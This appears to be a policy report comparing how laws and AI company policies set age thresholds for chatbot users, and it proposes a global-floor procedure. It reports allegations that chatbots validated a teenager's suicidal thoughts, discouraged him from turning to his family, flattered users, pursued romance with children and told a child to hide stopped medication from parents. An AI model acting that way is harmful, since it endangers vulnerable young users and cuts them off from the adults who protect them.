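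Britain's plan to lower the voting age is almost the reverse case, because the government had scientific support and didn't use it. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) argues that young people should have a say because decisions made now will affect their whole lives, and that voting early will build a lasting habit. Scotland and Wales already let 16-year-olds vote in their own elections, which must have made the proposal seem less radical. The bill would also let 16- and 17-year-olds make political donations.

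The fairness argument, though appealing, would also justify giving the vote to 10-year-olds, whom today's decisions will affect for even longer. The ministry isn't proposing that, so something about competence or independence has to explain why the line is at 16. Research on decisions made in calm conditions could have supplied part of that explanation.

The House of Commons held its final vote on the bill on 2 September 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), and the bill then went to the House of Lords. There, Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox proposed replacing 16 with 17 to make the government explain its choice. Lord Udny-Lister wanted to keep 18 so that the voting age would match the age for standing for election, according to the UK Parliament's list of amendments to the *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). In late November the bill was still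 at committee stage in the Lords, so the voting age for House of Commons elections was still 18.

Mississippi's attempt to change the age of majority ended sooner. FastDemocracy's *Age of majority; revise* (2026) records that the state Senate passed the bill in February, with 42 votes in favour, and that it died in a House committee on 3 March. A 20-year-old there is still a minor for many purposes, more because the bill failed in committee than because of psychological research on 20-year-olds.

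## What ages do laws on online services and chatbots set?

Many online services set their minimum age at 13, largely because of a 1998 American privacy law. Australia keeps children under 16 off social media, and new chatbot laws in California and New York protect users under 18. A 15-year-old is therefore old enough to give an American company her data, but she is too young for an Instagram account in Australia and counts as a minor when she uses ChatGPT in California.

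### Consenting to the use of data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to other services that know a particular user is under 13. Getting this consent is expensive, so many companies exclude children under 13 instead.

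Article 8 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets the age at which children can consent to an online service using their data. Below that age, a parent has to give or authorise the consent. The default is 16, but each member state can set it as low as 13. The commonly reported ages are 13 in Sweden, 14 in Italy, 15 in France and 16 in Germany. The United Kingdom uses 13. The rule applies when a company offers the service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal ground for using the child's data.

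In Germany, a young person reaches the age of sexual consent two years before they can agree on their own to a company using their data. The two ages have different purposes, since the data rule only determines when a company must involve a parent.

A data-consent age doesn't determine how an assistant should answer a 14-year-old's question about dieting. It may not even determine whether she needs a parent's permission, because companies can sometimes use data on another legal ground, such as a contract. The regulation's preamble also exempts preventive and counselling services offered directly to children from parental consent, much as the UN children's rights committee recommends.

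### Social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and parents can't waive this requirement. The law applies to services where people interact with each other, so it doesn't by itself stop a 15-year-old from using a chatbot. The British government plans restrictions for spring 2027, after consulting on options that included a ban for under-16s.

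The European Union has no single binding age for social media. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree, but its resolution isn't law. Denmark's government announced plans that month for a social media age limit of 15. California has chosen to restrict features instead of accounts. California's governor signed a law in September that stops platforms from using addictive features for users under 16, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

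Developmental research doesn't identify 16 as the age when peer influence ends. In Gardner and Steinberg's experiment, 18- to 22-year-olds still took more risks with peers present than alone.

### Adam's Law in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, ChatGPT allegedly validated Raine's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family.

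The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly as any AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), written by two lawyers, concludes that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer service bots, stand-alone voice assistants, chatbots that colleges provide only for education, and some video game characters.

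A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, companies determine age mainly from a signal sent by the user's device. A separate California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass on one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. If a web browser doesn't supply a signal, the company has to determine age another way, such as by estimating it from a face or checking an identity document. Draft state regulations would not accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient.

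A company that bars minors, as Anthropic does with Claude, avoids most of the other duties. It must still determine users' ages and publicly describe how it does so.

Companies that admit minors have to apply four default settings, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026):

- The chatbot doesn't carry memory from one conversation to another.
- It doesn't send push notifications.
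- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use of the company's chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. A 17-year-old whose account isn't linked to a parent's can't lift the two-hour limit, even to study chemistry. The limit also applies to a 40-year-old if the company uses these settings for everyone it doesn't know to be an adult.

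From age 16, the law lets a chatbot store old conversations for the user to continue, provided that the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile of her. It also appears to allow memory by default from that age if the company has effective safeguards. Companies must let parents shut off access for a child under 16 but needn't do so for older teenagers.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drinking, drug use or disordered eating. With a child, the chatbot must not express romantic interest, claim to have emotions, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or use praise "disproportionate to the context". These rules mostly concern encouragement and dependence, and the case for protecting teenagers from both is fairly good. The law explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

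The crisis rules address some of the dangers of alerting parents. When a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent, let the child reach a crisis line directly, or do both. It should not alert a parent if that could expose the child to serious harm, and it must tell the child when it sends an alert. Teenagers with linked accounts must also know beforehand that an alert is possible.

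The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of these duties begin on 1 July. Companies need an independent audit by 2029, except those with revenue below $500 million, which are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

### New York's twelve barred features

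New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not provide to anyone under 18. In simplified form, they are:

1. suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
2. claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
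3. presenting output as the chatbot's personal opinion, or making emotional appeals
4. flattery or sycophancy
5. unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions
6. using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
7. deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
8. any other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies in regulations
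9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help from adults and professionals
11. putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. sexually explicit material

The rule on flattery fits the research on encouragement fairly well, though the experiments involved peers. The rule on opinions is harder to defend. If a 17-year-old asks which of two essay openings is better, an assistant can probably tell her that the second is clearer but might break the law by saying it prefers the second.

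Some of the rules could make an assistant less safe. Suppose a girl mentions on Monday that she has stopped eating, then asks on Tuesday how to get through a long run. Read literally, the sixth rule stops the assistant from using what she said on Monday. California's restriction on memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's text has no such exception.

The fifth rule raises a similar problem if a teenager asks how many painkillers she can take and the assistant responds by asking whether she is thinking of hurting herself. New York's attorney general probably wouldn't punish that question, especially since an older state law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*) requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal statements by users of any age. But a nervous company might still prefer its assistant not to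 ask.

The law covers almost any conversational AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so general assistants probably have to comply. A company may provide the twelve features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. An adult who refuses the check therefore gets the version for minors. Until the state issues detailed rules, companies must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

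The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The text of the law and ABC News both give 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, and notes that the governor's approval memo may have changed the date. A company would be wise to prepare for January.

### Colorado, Congress and China

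Colorado's law also starts on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) requires companies to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages. Once a company knows that a user is a minor, it can't offer points or rewards for using the chatbot more, and it must take feasible measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. The law doesn't appear to limit flattery, opinions or hours of use.

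Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 the House of Representatives approved an online safety package by 267 votes to 117, but the package left out the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals covering addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

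China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required these services to have a special mode for minors and to get a guardian's explicit consent before a minor used them for emotional companionship. Guardians would be able to receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit a child's time on the service. The final rules may differ in their details. Chinese privacy law also requires a guardian's consent to use the data of a child under 14.

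These laws give parents different roles. Under the Chinese draft, a parent could permit emotional companionship. In New York, a parent can't permit any of the twelve features. In California, parents control time and memory but not how the chatbot behaves.

### The same rules at 13 and 17

| | California | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
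| Different rules below 18 | At 16, for memory and parental shut-off | None | None in the official summary |
| User of unknown age | Determine age or protect everyone | No barred features until checked | Estimate age |
| Emotional ties | No romance, claimed emotions or encouraged reliance | No claimed emotions or relationship | No simulated emotional dependence |
| Limits on time | One hour a session, two hours a day | None | None in the official summary |

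All three American laws treat a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old almost alike. California's age signal would let a chatbot distinguish them, but the law makes little use of the age bands. Treating them alike is reasonable for romance, dependence and encouragement of dangerous behaviour, for the same reasons that count against splitting OpenAI's teenage tier at 16.

A single rule for all minors is harder to defend for limits on time. A daily cap restricts ordinary questions and homework along with everything else, and research on risk-taking doesn't suggest that two hours is the right amount for both a 17-year-old and a 9-year-old. California lets parents raise the limit, but this helps only teenagers whose parents are willing to link an account.

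### What evidence did lawmakers cite?

The Assembly committee relied mainly on lawsuits, studies of sycophancy and a letter from 42 state attorneys general. The letter collected parents' reports of chatbots pursuing romantic relationships with children and encouraging eating disorders. In one report, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents. These are allegations, and they don't measure how common such behaviour is.

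Much of the evidence applies equally to adults. In one study the committee cites, AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot also made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The committee's list of deaths and violence includes users aged 20 and 23. The committee also quotes an argument that effortless companionship could give unrealistic expectations to young people who are still learning how relationships work. However, its analysis doesn't draw on studies comparing adolescents with adults.

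The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) says the full effects of replacing human connection with AI are unknown, especially for children. A June draft would have required companies to assess how risks differed "across age groups and developmental stages". The final law requires an assessment of risks to children but omits that phrase. The dropped requirement might have produced some of the missing evidence.

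The office of State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsors New York's bill, says it draws on "the most current research on AI companions". As support for the bill, Common Sense Media's *S9051* (2026) lists product tests, a survey of how teenagers use AI companions, and seven lawsuits against OpenAI. More than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026). Their endorsement deserves some weight because they see distressed young people, but it doesn't measure the effect of any of the twelve features.

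### Objections and replies

In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, which would have kept minors from using chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He worried that minors would lose useful tools, arguing that the bill might lead to a total ban for them and that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) criticised an earlier draft of New York's law on the same grounds.

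Supporters answer that the danger is too serious to wait. Common Sense Media (2026) warns that a chatbot can quickly turn from a homework helper into a sexualised relationship or a "suicide coach". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that what happened to Adam Raine "is not an edge case; it is a warning" (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026). Supporters can also point out that the laws restrict how chatbots behave without banning teenagers from using them.

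California's law gives companies a reason to exclude minors. A company that bars them avoids the required risk assessments, default settings and audits, so a small company might decide that serving teenagers isn't worth the work. A 16-year-old would then avoid the chatbot's flattery but also lose its help with schoolwork.

Age checks also affect adults, because a company can't identify minors without checking other people too. New York limits the intrusion by requiring companies to delete information from an age check immediately, with narrow exceptions. CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, objected that parts of an earlier draft seemed to impose duties towards users of every age. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted to protect all users, which would remove the need for age checks. That approach makes sense for a ban on encouraging dependence, but few adults would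 accept a two-hour limit.

Vague wording may cause the most trouble in practice. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a prosecutor might treat "well done" as flattery even if a teacher would consider it ordinary encouragement for a 14-year-old who has solved a hard problem. California's wording, "disproportionate to the context", is better because it allows deserved praise. But its law also applies to severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child", a phrase that has to cover children from seven to 17.

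State laws also overlap and conflict. TechNet, an industry group, complained that California's draft duplicated the state's 2025 chatbot law, and the final version repealed the older rules for minors. According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age-estimation methods as California's. States' differing rules on how chatbots must behave will be harder to reconcile. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June 2026 the White House offered to support federal online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws. Such a deal could give companies a single set of rules, though perhaps a weaker one.

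Some critics also object to national rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) that a federal proposal would override families' different choices about AI.

### What courts have decided

Most of the relevant rulings concern social media. Judges have blocked several state laws under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including speech that minors want to hear.

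In the ruling most relevant to California's time limits, a federal court in Virginia issued a preliminary injunction in February 2026, suspending the state's daily limits on minors' social media use while the case continues. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the state still had to comply with the First Amendment despite its legitimate interest in protecting children. In December 2025 another federal judge blocked an Arkansas ban on platform features that companies know can be harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). New York's list of unsafe features could face a similar challenge.

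Courts disagree more about age checks. Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked Louisiana's age-verification law for social media. But the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age verification and parental consent while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). In March 2026, a federal appeals court also declined to block an age-estimation requirement in California's children's internet law, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). The court found that the industry group challenging the requirement had not shown it was likely to win. The decision was based on the evidence so far, so a later challenge could still succeed.

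Chatbots may receive less First Amendment protection than social media, because no person chooses each sentence they produce. In 2025 a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence in a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, and the case later settled. The Assembly committee's staff go further and argue that governments can restrict an AI that operates on its own. But the committee also quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein's warning that such restrictions might violate people's rights. For example, a teenager's claim to an accurate answer about contraception doesn't depend on whether the chatbot itself has rights.

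## How can one policy carry different legal ages?

OpenAI's Joanne Jang told The Verge in 2024 that she hoped the first version of the company's Model Spec would help people discuss questions such as "if models should follow the law, whose law?" This question is especially awkward when users are young, because a 17-year-old can legally buy beer in Munich but not in Chicago, and the same model may answer her in both cities.

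A company could apply one age everywhere, the strictest law everywhere, or local law everywhere. It could also set a *global floor*, a protection that applies everywhere and that local laws can add to but not lower. Any of these designs would treat most users acceptably, so it is more useful to compare the users each one treats worst.

### Four designs and their worst cases

If a company treats everyone under 18 as a minor for every purpose, its rule is easy to understand and doesn't depend on where a user is, but 18 is too low for some purposes and too high for others. An 18-year-old in Texas could get help buying whisky three years before she may legally buy it, while a 16-year-old in Glasgow could get no help with a tenancy that she may legally sign. Raising the age to 21 would fix the problem in Texas but make the one in Glasgow worse.

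A single age works for rules that don't depend on local law. For instance, OpenAI shows no advertisements to teenagers on any of its plans, and it can apply that rule without knowing a country's drinking age.

Following the strictest law everywhere would restrict people under laws that were never meant for them, even though it sounds cautious. A 20-year-old in Paris would count as a minor for many purposes because Mississippi sets its age of majority at 21, which would be absurd but mostly annoying. The worst case would be losing access to information. If a single government banned telling teenagers about contraception, a girl in Stockholm couldn't get an answer about it either.

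Sometimes no law is the strictest. One country might require a clinic to tell parents that a 15-year-old has asked for contraception, while another might require the clinic to keep the request confidential. Both rules are meant to protect the 15-year-old, but a single policy can't follow both.

Following local law everywhere also leaves gaps, because most laws don't cover most of what an assistant does. Where no law stops a chatbot from professing love to a 13-year-old, a company with this policy would have no rule against it. Legal adulthood can also depend on things other than age. In Nebraska, people stop being minors when they turn 19 or marry, whichever comes first (Justia, *2023 Nebraska Revised Statutes*, 2023). A company that tied its protections to legal adulthood would remove them from a married 17-year-old there and keep them for an unmarried 18-year-old. If the 17-year-old's husband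 is much older and controls her money, she needs those protections more than the 18-year-old does.

A global floor with local additions avoids these results because the 13-year-old and the married 17-year-old keep the same basic protections everywhere. But a government could still use a local addition to ban answers about contraception. Although the ban would not spread to other countries as it would under the strictest-law design, girls in that country would still lose those answers.

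### An adult in one country and a minor in another

Courts faced conflicting legal ages long before chatbots existed. *Private international law* is the rules a court uses to decide which country's law governs a dispute with foreign connections. One of its best-known cases concerns a young Mexican named Lizardi, who bought jewellery in Paris. He was over 22, an adult under French law but still a minor under Mexican law, and he argued that the purchases didn't bind him.

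On 16 January 1861 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled against Lizardi. Normally, a foreigner's home law decided whether he could make a contract. The judges made an exception because a French seller could not be expected to know every nation's age of majority. The sellers only had to have acted in good faith and without carelessness. They had seen no sign that Lizardi was a minor, the price was high but in keeping with his fortune, and his family had been present and not objected.

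The exception spread to many other countries and now appears in Article 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I. The article applies when two people make a contract while in the same country. Someone who has the legal capacity to make the contract under that country's law can rely on being a minor under another country's law only if the other party knew this or was negligent in not knowing it.

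An AI company can't rely much on this. A jeweller in 1861 had no easy way to look up Mexican law, but a company that holds a user's country and date of birth can look up the relevant age in seconds. Article 13 also requires both parties to be in the same country, and a teenager in Lyon is usually in a different country from the company that runs her chatbot. The preamble to Rome I fits her situation better. It calls for protecting consumers under the mandatory rules of the country where they live, if the company directs its business there.

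*Contractual capacity in private international law* (Fredericks, 2016) compares the written rules of more than 50 legal systems. Most start with the law of the person's nationality, domicile or habitual residence. Many also treat the person as capable if they are capable under the law of the place where the contract was made. Fredericks found no system that required someone to be capable under all the relevant laws. This is only modest evidence against the strictest-law design, because these rules exist partly to keep trade moving, and a chatbot's conduct towards a child raises other concerns.

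The French scholars whom Fredericks cites would expect more care from a seller of luxury goods than from a seller of daily essentials. An assistant could sensibly make a similar distinction by checking which country the user is in before helping with a two-year lease, but not before helping with a bus pass.

Another rule deals with people who move. Lawyers call it *semel maior, semper maior*, meaning "once an adult, always an adult". Switzerland's *Federal Act on Private International Law (PILA)* (1987), for example, provides that moving home does not affect a capacity to act that someone has already acquired. Fredericks lists 17 legal systems with a rule of this kind and gives examples from a German textbook, in which a person changes nationality:

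| Age at the change | Old age of majority | New age of majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 21 | 18 | Adult at 18 |
| 19 | 21 | 18 | Adult immediately |
| 17 | 18 | 21 | Adult at 21 |
| 19 | 18 | 21 | Remains an adult |

Two 20-year-olds with the same new nationality can therefore differ in legal status because one changed nationality at 17 and the other at 19. This is untidy, but without the rule, a woman who had run her own affairs for a year would legally become a child again when she changed nationality.

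Countries disagree about whether a person's nationality or residence should determine which country's law applies to them. Max-EuP 2012's *Personal Law* traces the preference for nationality to Pasquale Stanislao Mancini, a 19th-century Italian jurist. Germany now uses habitual residence to decide who can make a contract, according to the European Judicial Network's *Which country's law applies?*. Residence is also the better choice for a chatbot, because it has no good reason to ask a 15-year-old about her nationality.

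The governing law can also depend on what the person is doing. *General capacity to make a disposition of property upon death* gives the example of a 17-year-old Italian who lives in France and wants to make a will. French law decides whether he can, even if Italian law would not allow it. A company could likewise ask which law governs a particular act, rather than whether the user is an adult in general.

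Courts also have something like a global floor. The European Judicial Network explains that a German court will not apply a foreign law if the result would be manifestly incompatible with basic principles of justice, which generally means a serious violation of fundamental rights. But according to Fredericks, two leading French scholars, Batiffol and Lagarde, hold that a different age of majority is not in itself a reason to reject foreign law. This seems a good distinction for a company to copy. It has no reason to object when Nebraska picks 19 and Japan picks 18, and it can apply its floor only to rules that would expose a child to serious harm.

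### One questionnaire, many ratings

The video game industry already uses one system to assign different age ratings in different regions. Game rating authorities founded the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in 2013, according to IARC. A developer fills in one questionnaire about a game or app, and IARC uses the answers to assign a rating for each region. Online shops show each customer the rating for their region. The system has rated more than 19 million games and apps. Xbox's *Game Rating Information* also lists generic ratings of 3+, 7+, 12+, 16+ and 18+.

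A policy can describe content or requests separately from the ages that apply to them. A game's developer describes its violence once, and each region decides how old a player should be. An AI company could likewise have its software label a request "buying alcohol" in every country, then look up the local age in a table. When Japan raised its age of sexual consent, a company with such a table would have had to update one entry, without retraining its model.

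IARC's labels also need checking because they depend on developers' answers. Rating authorities test products after release and adjust ratings where necessary, according to the ESRB, the American rating board. An assistant is harder to check because it writes something new in every conversation, whereas a game changes only when its developer updates it. A rating also can't take account of who is asking or why. "Contains alcohol" is a useful label for a parent choosing a game, but an assistant has to distinguish a girl who wants to buy vodka from one whose friend has drunk too much.

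### What OpenAI lets localisation change

OpenAI is adapting its models for particular countries, beginning with a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT should tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, and should also identify anything added.

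These limits would help a 15-year-old considerably. She might get a more formal answer in one country than in another, but she would get the same facts about pregnancy unless a law removed some of them, and she would know if it had.

The limits have gaps, however. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec stops localisation from overriding the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a government could perhaps change an answer by passing a law, though not by stating a preference. The promises about disclosure and easy access to safety-critical information also cover only OpenAI's own consumer products. The company encourages outside developers to follow them but doesn't require it, so a 15-year-old using another firm's homework app might never learn that something had been left out.

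Other parts of the Model Spec come closer to a true floor. OpenAI bars the use of its models in any deployment to create child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Under-18 Principles as safeguards added to the hard rules that protect everyone. The same post describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do, so ChatGPT may not observe a limit that OpenAI has published.

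### A procedure

The procedure below is original to this report. It combines a global floor with lawyers' practice of choosing which law applies to each kind of act. No company is known to have tested it.

1. Check whether the request would breach the global floor. If it would, decline that part, whatever local law permits.
2. Divide what is left into parts and sort each one using the table below.
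3. Look for signs that someone is in danger or under pressure, even if everything described is legal.
4. If a local law has changed the answer, tell the user.

| Kind of request | Examples | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own conduct | Professing love, writing a strict diet plan | The global floor, which local law may raise |
| Information about law and health | How the contraceptive pill works, what the drinking age is | Open to all ages, in a suitable form |
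| Help with an age-restricted act | Buying beer, signing a lease | The law where the act will happen |
| Handling of data | Storing chats, building a profile | The law governing the service |

**The assistant's own conduct** covers how it treats the user and what it makes for her. Strict diet plans belong here because the assistant withholds them from a 15-year-old to protect her health, and she is still growing whichever country she is in. The floor and the ban on romantic or sexual behaviour towards minors both cover everyone under 18, and no age of consent, marriage or parent's permission can lift the ban.

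Local law may add to a policy's minimum protections, as California does by limiting how long a minor can use a chatbot. But a new restriction doesn't always add protection. New York's limit on memory, for instance, could make an assistant less safe for a girl who has stopped eating. A company should read a rule like that as narrowly as its wording allows and ask the regulator to confirm that reading.

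**Information** is open to users of every age because teenagers can reason well in calm conditions and knowing the facts may make them safer. A 13-year-old might get a shorter and plainer explanation than a 17-year-old, but not a misleading one.

**Help with an age-restricted act** depends on where the act will happen, which may not be where the user is typing. If a 17-year-old in Ohio is planning a trip to Munich, her question is about German law. The assistant can ask where she will be instead of tracking her location. If she doesn't want to answer, it can explain that the legal age varies by place and give the most likely ones.

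This rule is a simplification. A court may consider the law of a person's home country if she signed a contract abroad, and some countries prosecute their own citizens for sexual offences against children committed elsewhere. For a serious commitment, the assistant should mention that another country's law may also matter.

It can be difficult to tell information from help. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes how OpenAI loosened its rule on illegal activity, from telling its model not to "promote, facilitate or engage" in it to telling the model not to break the law itself. The newer rule gives adults more freedom but is too loose for a 15-year-old who wants help getting vodka. A workable test is whether the answer would be useful to someone who had no intention of acting on it. An explanation of how alcohol affects a teenager's body would pass, while a list of shops that don't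 check ID would be useful mainly to someone who wanted to buy alcohol illegally.

**Data rules** should follow the law governing the service, and the company should apply them to the account as a whole. Otherwise a German 15-year-old's privacy settings might change during a weekend in Sweden, where the age of data consent is lower.

An assistant will sometimes sort a request wrongly, as An and colleagues' classifier did with teenagers' messages. If it mistakes a request for information for a request for help, it needlessly refuses a teenager. If it mistakes its own conduct for help with a legal act, it might conclude that a low age of consent permits a romantic roleplay. Checking the floor first prevents the second, worse mistake.

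### Three tests of coherence

A company can check whether its rules fit together without settling every argument about where the ages should be.

*Protection never rises with age.* If two users differ only in age, no protection should be stronger for the older one. Tying protections to legal adulthood fails this test in Nebraska because of the married 17-year-old. The test applies to the rules, not to the number of warnings, so an assistant may warn a 17-year-old about drinking and driving but not a 13-year-old who can't drive.

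*Each line has a stated reason.* The law against selling beer to a 15-year-old is a good reason not to help her buy it, but it isn't a reason to refuse to explain what beer does. If the company can't write down a reason that a teenager could read and dispute, it should drop the line or move it.

*Crossing a border never reduces a child's minimum protections.* A 15-year-old who travels from California to a country with no chatbot law might lose California's time limits, which are a local addition, but the assistant still should not flirt with her. This test complements retained majority, which lets young adults keep their freedoms when they travel.

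The tests on age and borders are easy to automate. A company could send the same request 180 times, changing only the user's age (13 to 18) and country (30 in all), and compare the answers. Giving a 17-year-old more protection than a 14-year-old, or leaving out some of the minimum protections in one country, would point to a mistake. Only people can judge whether the stated reasons are good.

### Beer at 17

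A 17-year-old asks an AI assistant which beer to buy for a barbecue. If she is in Germany, the assistant can suggest one, because the legal age for buying beer there is 16. In the United States the age is 21, so the assistant shouldn't help her get beer, though it can explain the law and suggest something without alcohol. If the German girl asks which vodka to buy, she gets much the same answer as the American, because the German age for spirits is 18.

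The assistant answers questions about buying alcohol according to local law, so an American exchange student in Munich gets the German answer and a German student in Chicago gets the American one. In both countries it can explain how alcohol affects the body and what to do if a friend passes out. It shouldn't urge either girl to drink or invent a drinking game for her, because those would be the assistant's own actions, and her age matters more there than the law on selling alcohol.

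A company might prefer not to help anyone under 18 choose alcohol in any country. That is defensible, since a 17-year-old loses little by choosing a beer without help, but the company should give health as its reason. It can't truthfully tell a German 17-year-old that the law forbids her to buy beer. OpenAI's safety policies for outside developers have a category for age-restricted goods, and a developer who filled it in with American age limits would give German teenagers false information about their law.

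### A lease at 18

An 18-year-old in Omaha asks for help understanding a lease before she signs it. She is legally a minor (Hermann 2026, *Nebraska's Age of Majority is 19*). An assistant following the crude rule that minors can't make contracts would wrongly tell her that she needs a parent's signature. The Nebraska statute lets an 18-year-old enter a binding lease of any kind.

It makes an exception for wards of the state, such as young people in state care. The assistant should mention this exception to any 18-year-old who asks, without requiring her to reveal whether it applies to her. A young woman leaving foster care may need a flat more urgently than her classmates do, and a confident general answer would mislead her.

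If she also asks about treatment for her knee, she may need a parent's permission. But under Nebraska law, a parent can sign a power of attorney that lets an 18-year-old consent to her own care for up to a year. This provision also excludes wards of the state. Telling her about this option is far more useful than telling her she is too young.

The floor ends at 18 in Nebraska as elsewhere, so the state's age of majority, 19, doesn't automatically put her in the assistant's teenage tier. A Nebraska chatbot law that covered everyone under 19 would put her there, as a local addition to the floor.

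### A question about the law at 15

Suppose two 15-year-old girls, one in France and one in Ireland, ask an AI assistant what the age of sexual consent is. The assistant should answer both, because the law exists to protect them. It should tell the French girl that the age is 15 and the Irish girl that it is 17. It should also tell each girl that reaching that age gives nobody a right to sex with her, which legal protections continue afterwards, and where she can get confidential advice.

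Now suppose each girl adds that a 26-year-old she met online wants to see her alone and has asked her to keep it secret. The assistant should be equally concerned in both countries, because the age difference and the secrecy are warning signs whether or not a prosecutor could bring a case. It should tell each girl that she has done nothing wrong and doesn't have to reply or go, and help her find an adult she trusts, or a helpline if she doesn't feel safe at home. It shouldn't begin by telling the French girl that she has reached the age of consent, because she could easily take that as reassurance about the man.

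If the 26-year-old asks for help persuading a 15-year-old to meet him, the assistant should refuse in both countries. Helping an adult pursue a minor would breach the floor, which is never overridden by the law where the act will happen.

### When local law forbids the answer

The procedure opens health information to every age, but a country might make it an offence to tell anyone under 18 about contraception. Its government would describe the law as protecting children, and a company that accepts local additions would seem bound to accept this one. Yet the UN children's rights convention, as its committee interprets it, supports giving teenagers this information. A company trying to respect the country's law could therefore deny a girl there something that human rights law protects.

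One reply is that such a law takes a protection away, so it isn't a local addition. If accurate health information is part of the floor, no local law can lower it. This reply is consistent, and a German court does something similar when it refuses to apply a foreign law that would seriously violate fundamental rights. But the court is applying its own country's constitution, usually to people with some connection to that country. A company would be overruling a legislature on the legislature's own territory, and the government could fine it, block its service or arrest its local staff. If the service disappeared, the girl would lose its other answers too.

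A company that decides for itself which child-protection laws to obey needs a principle narrower than its own opinion of the law. Many people would approve if a company defied a ban on information about contraception because the ban restricts speech. They might be less pleased if it used the same reasoning to ignore New York's rules on flattering children.

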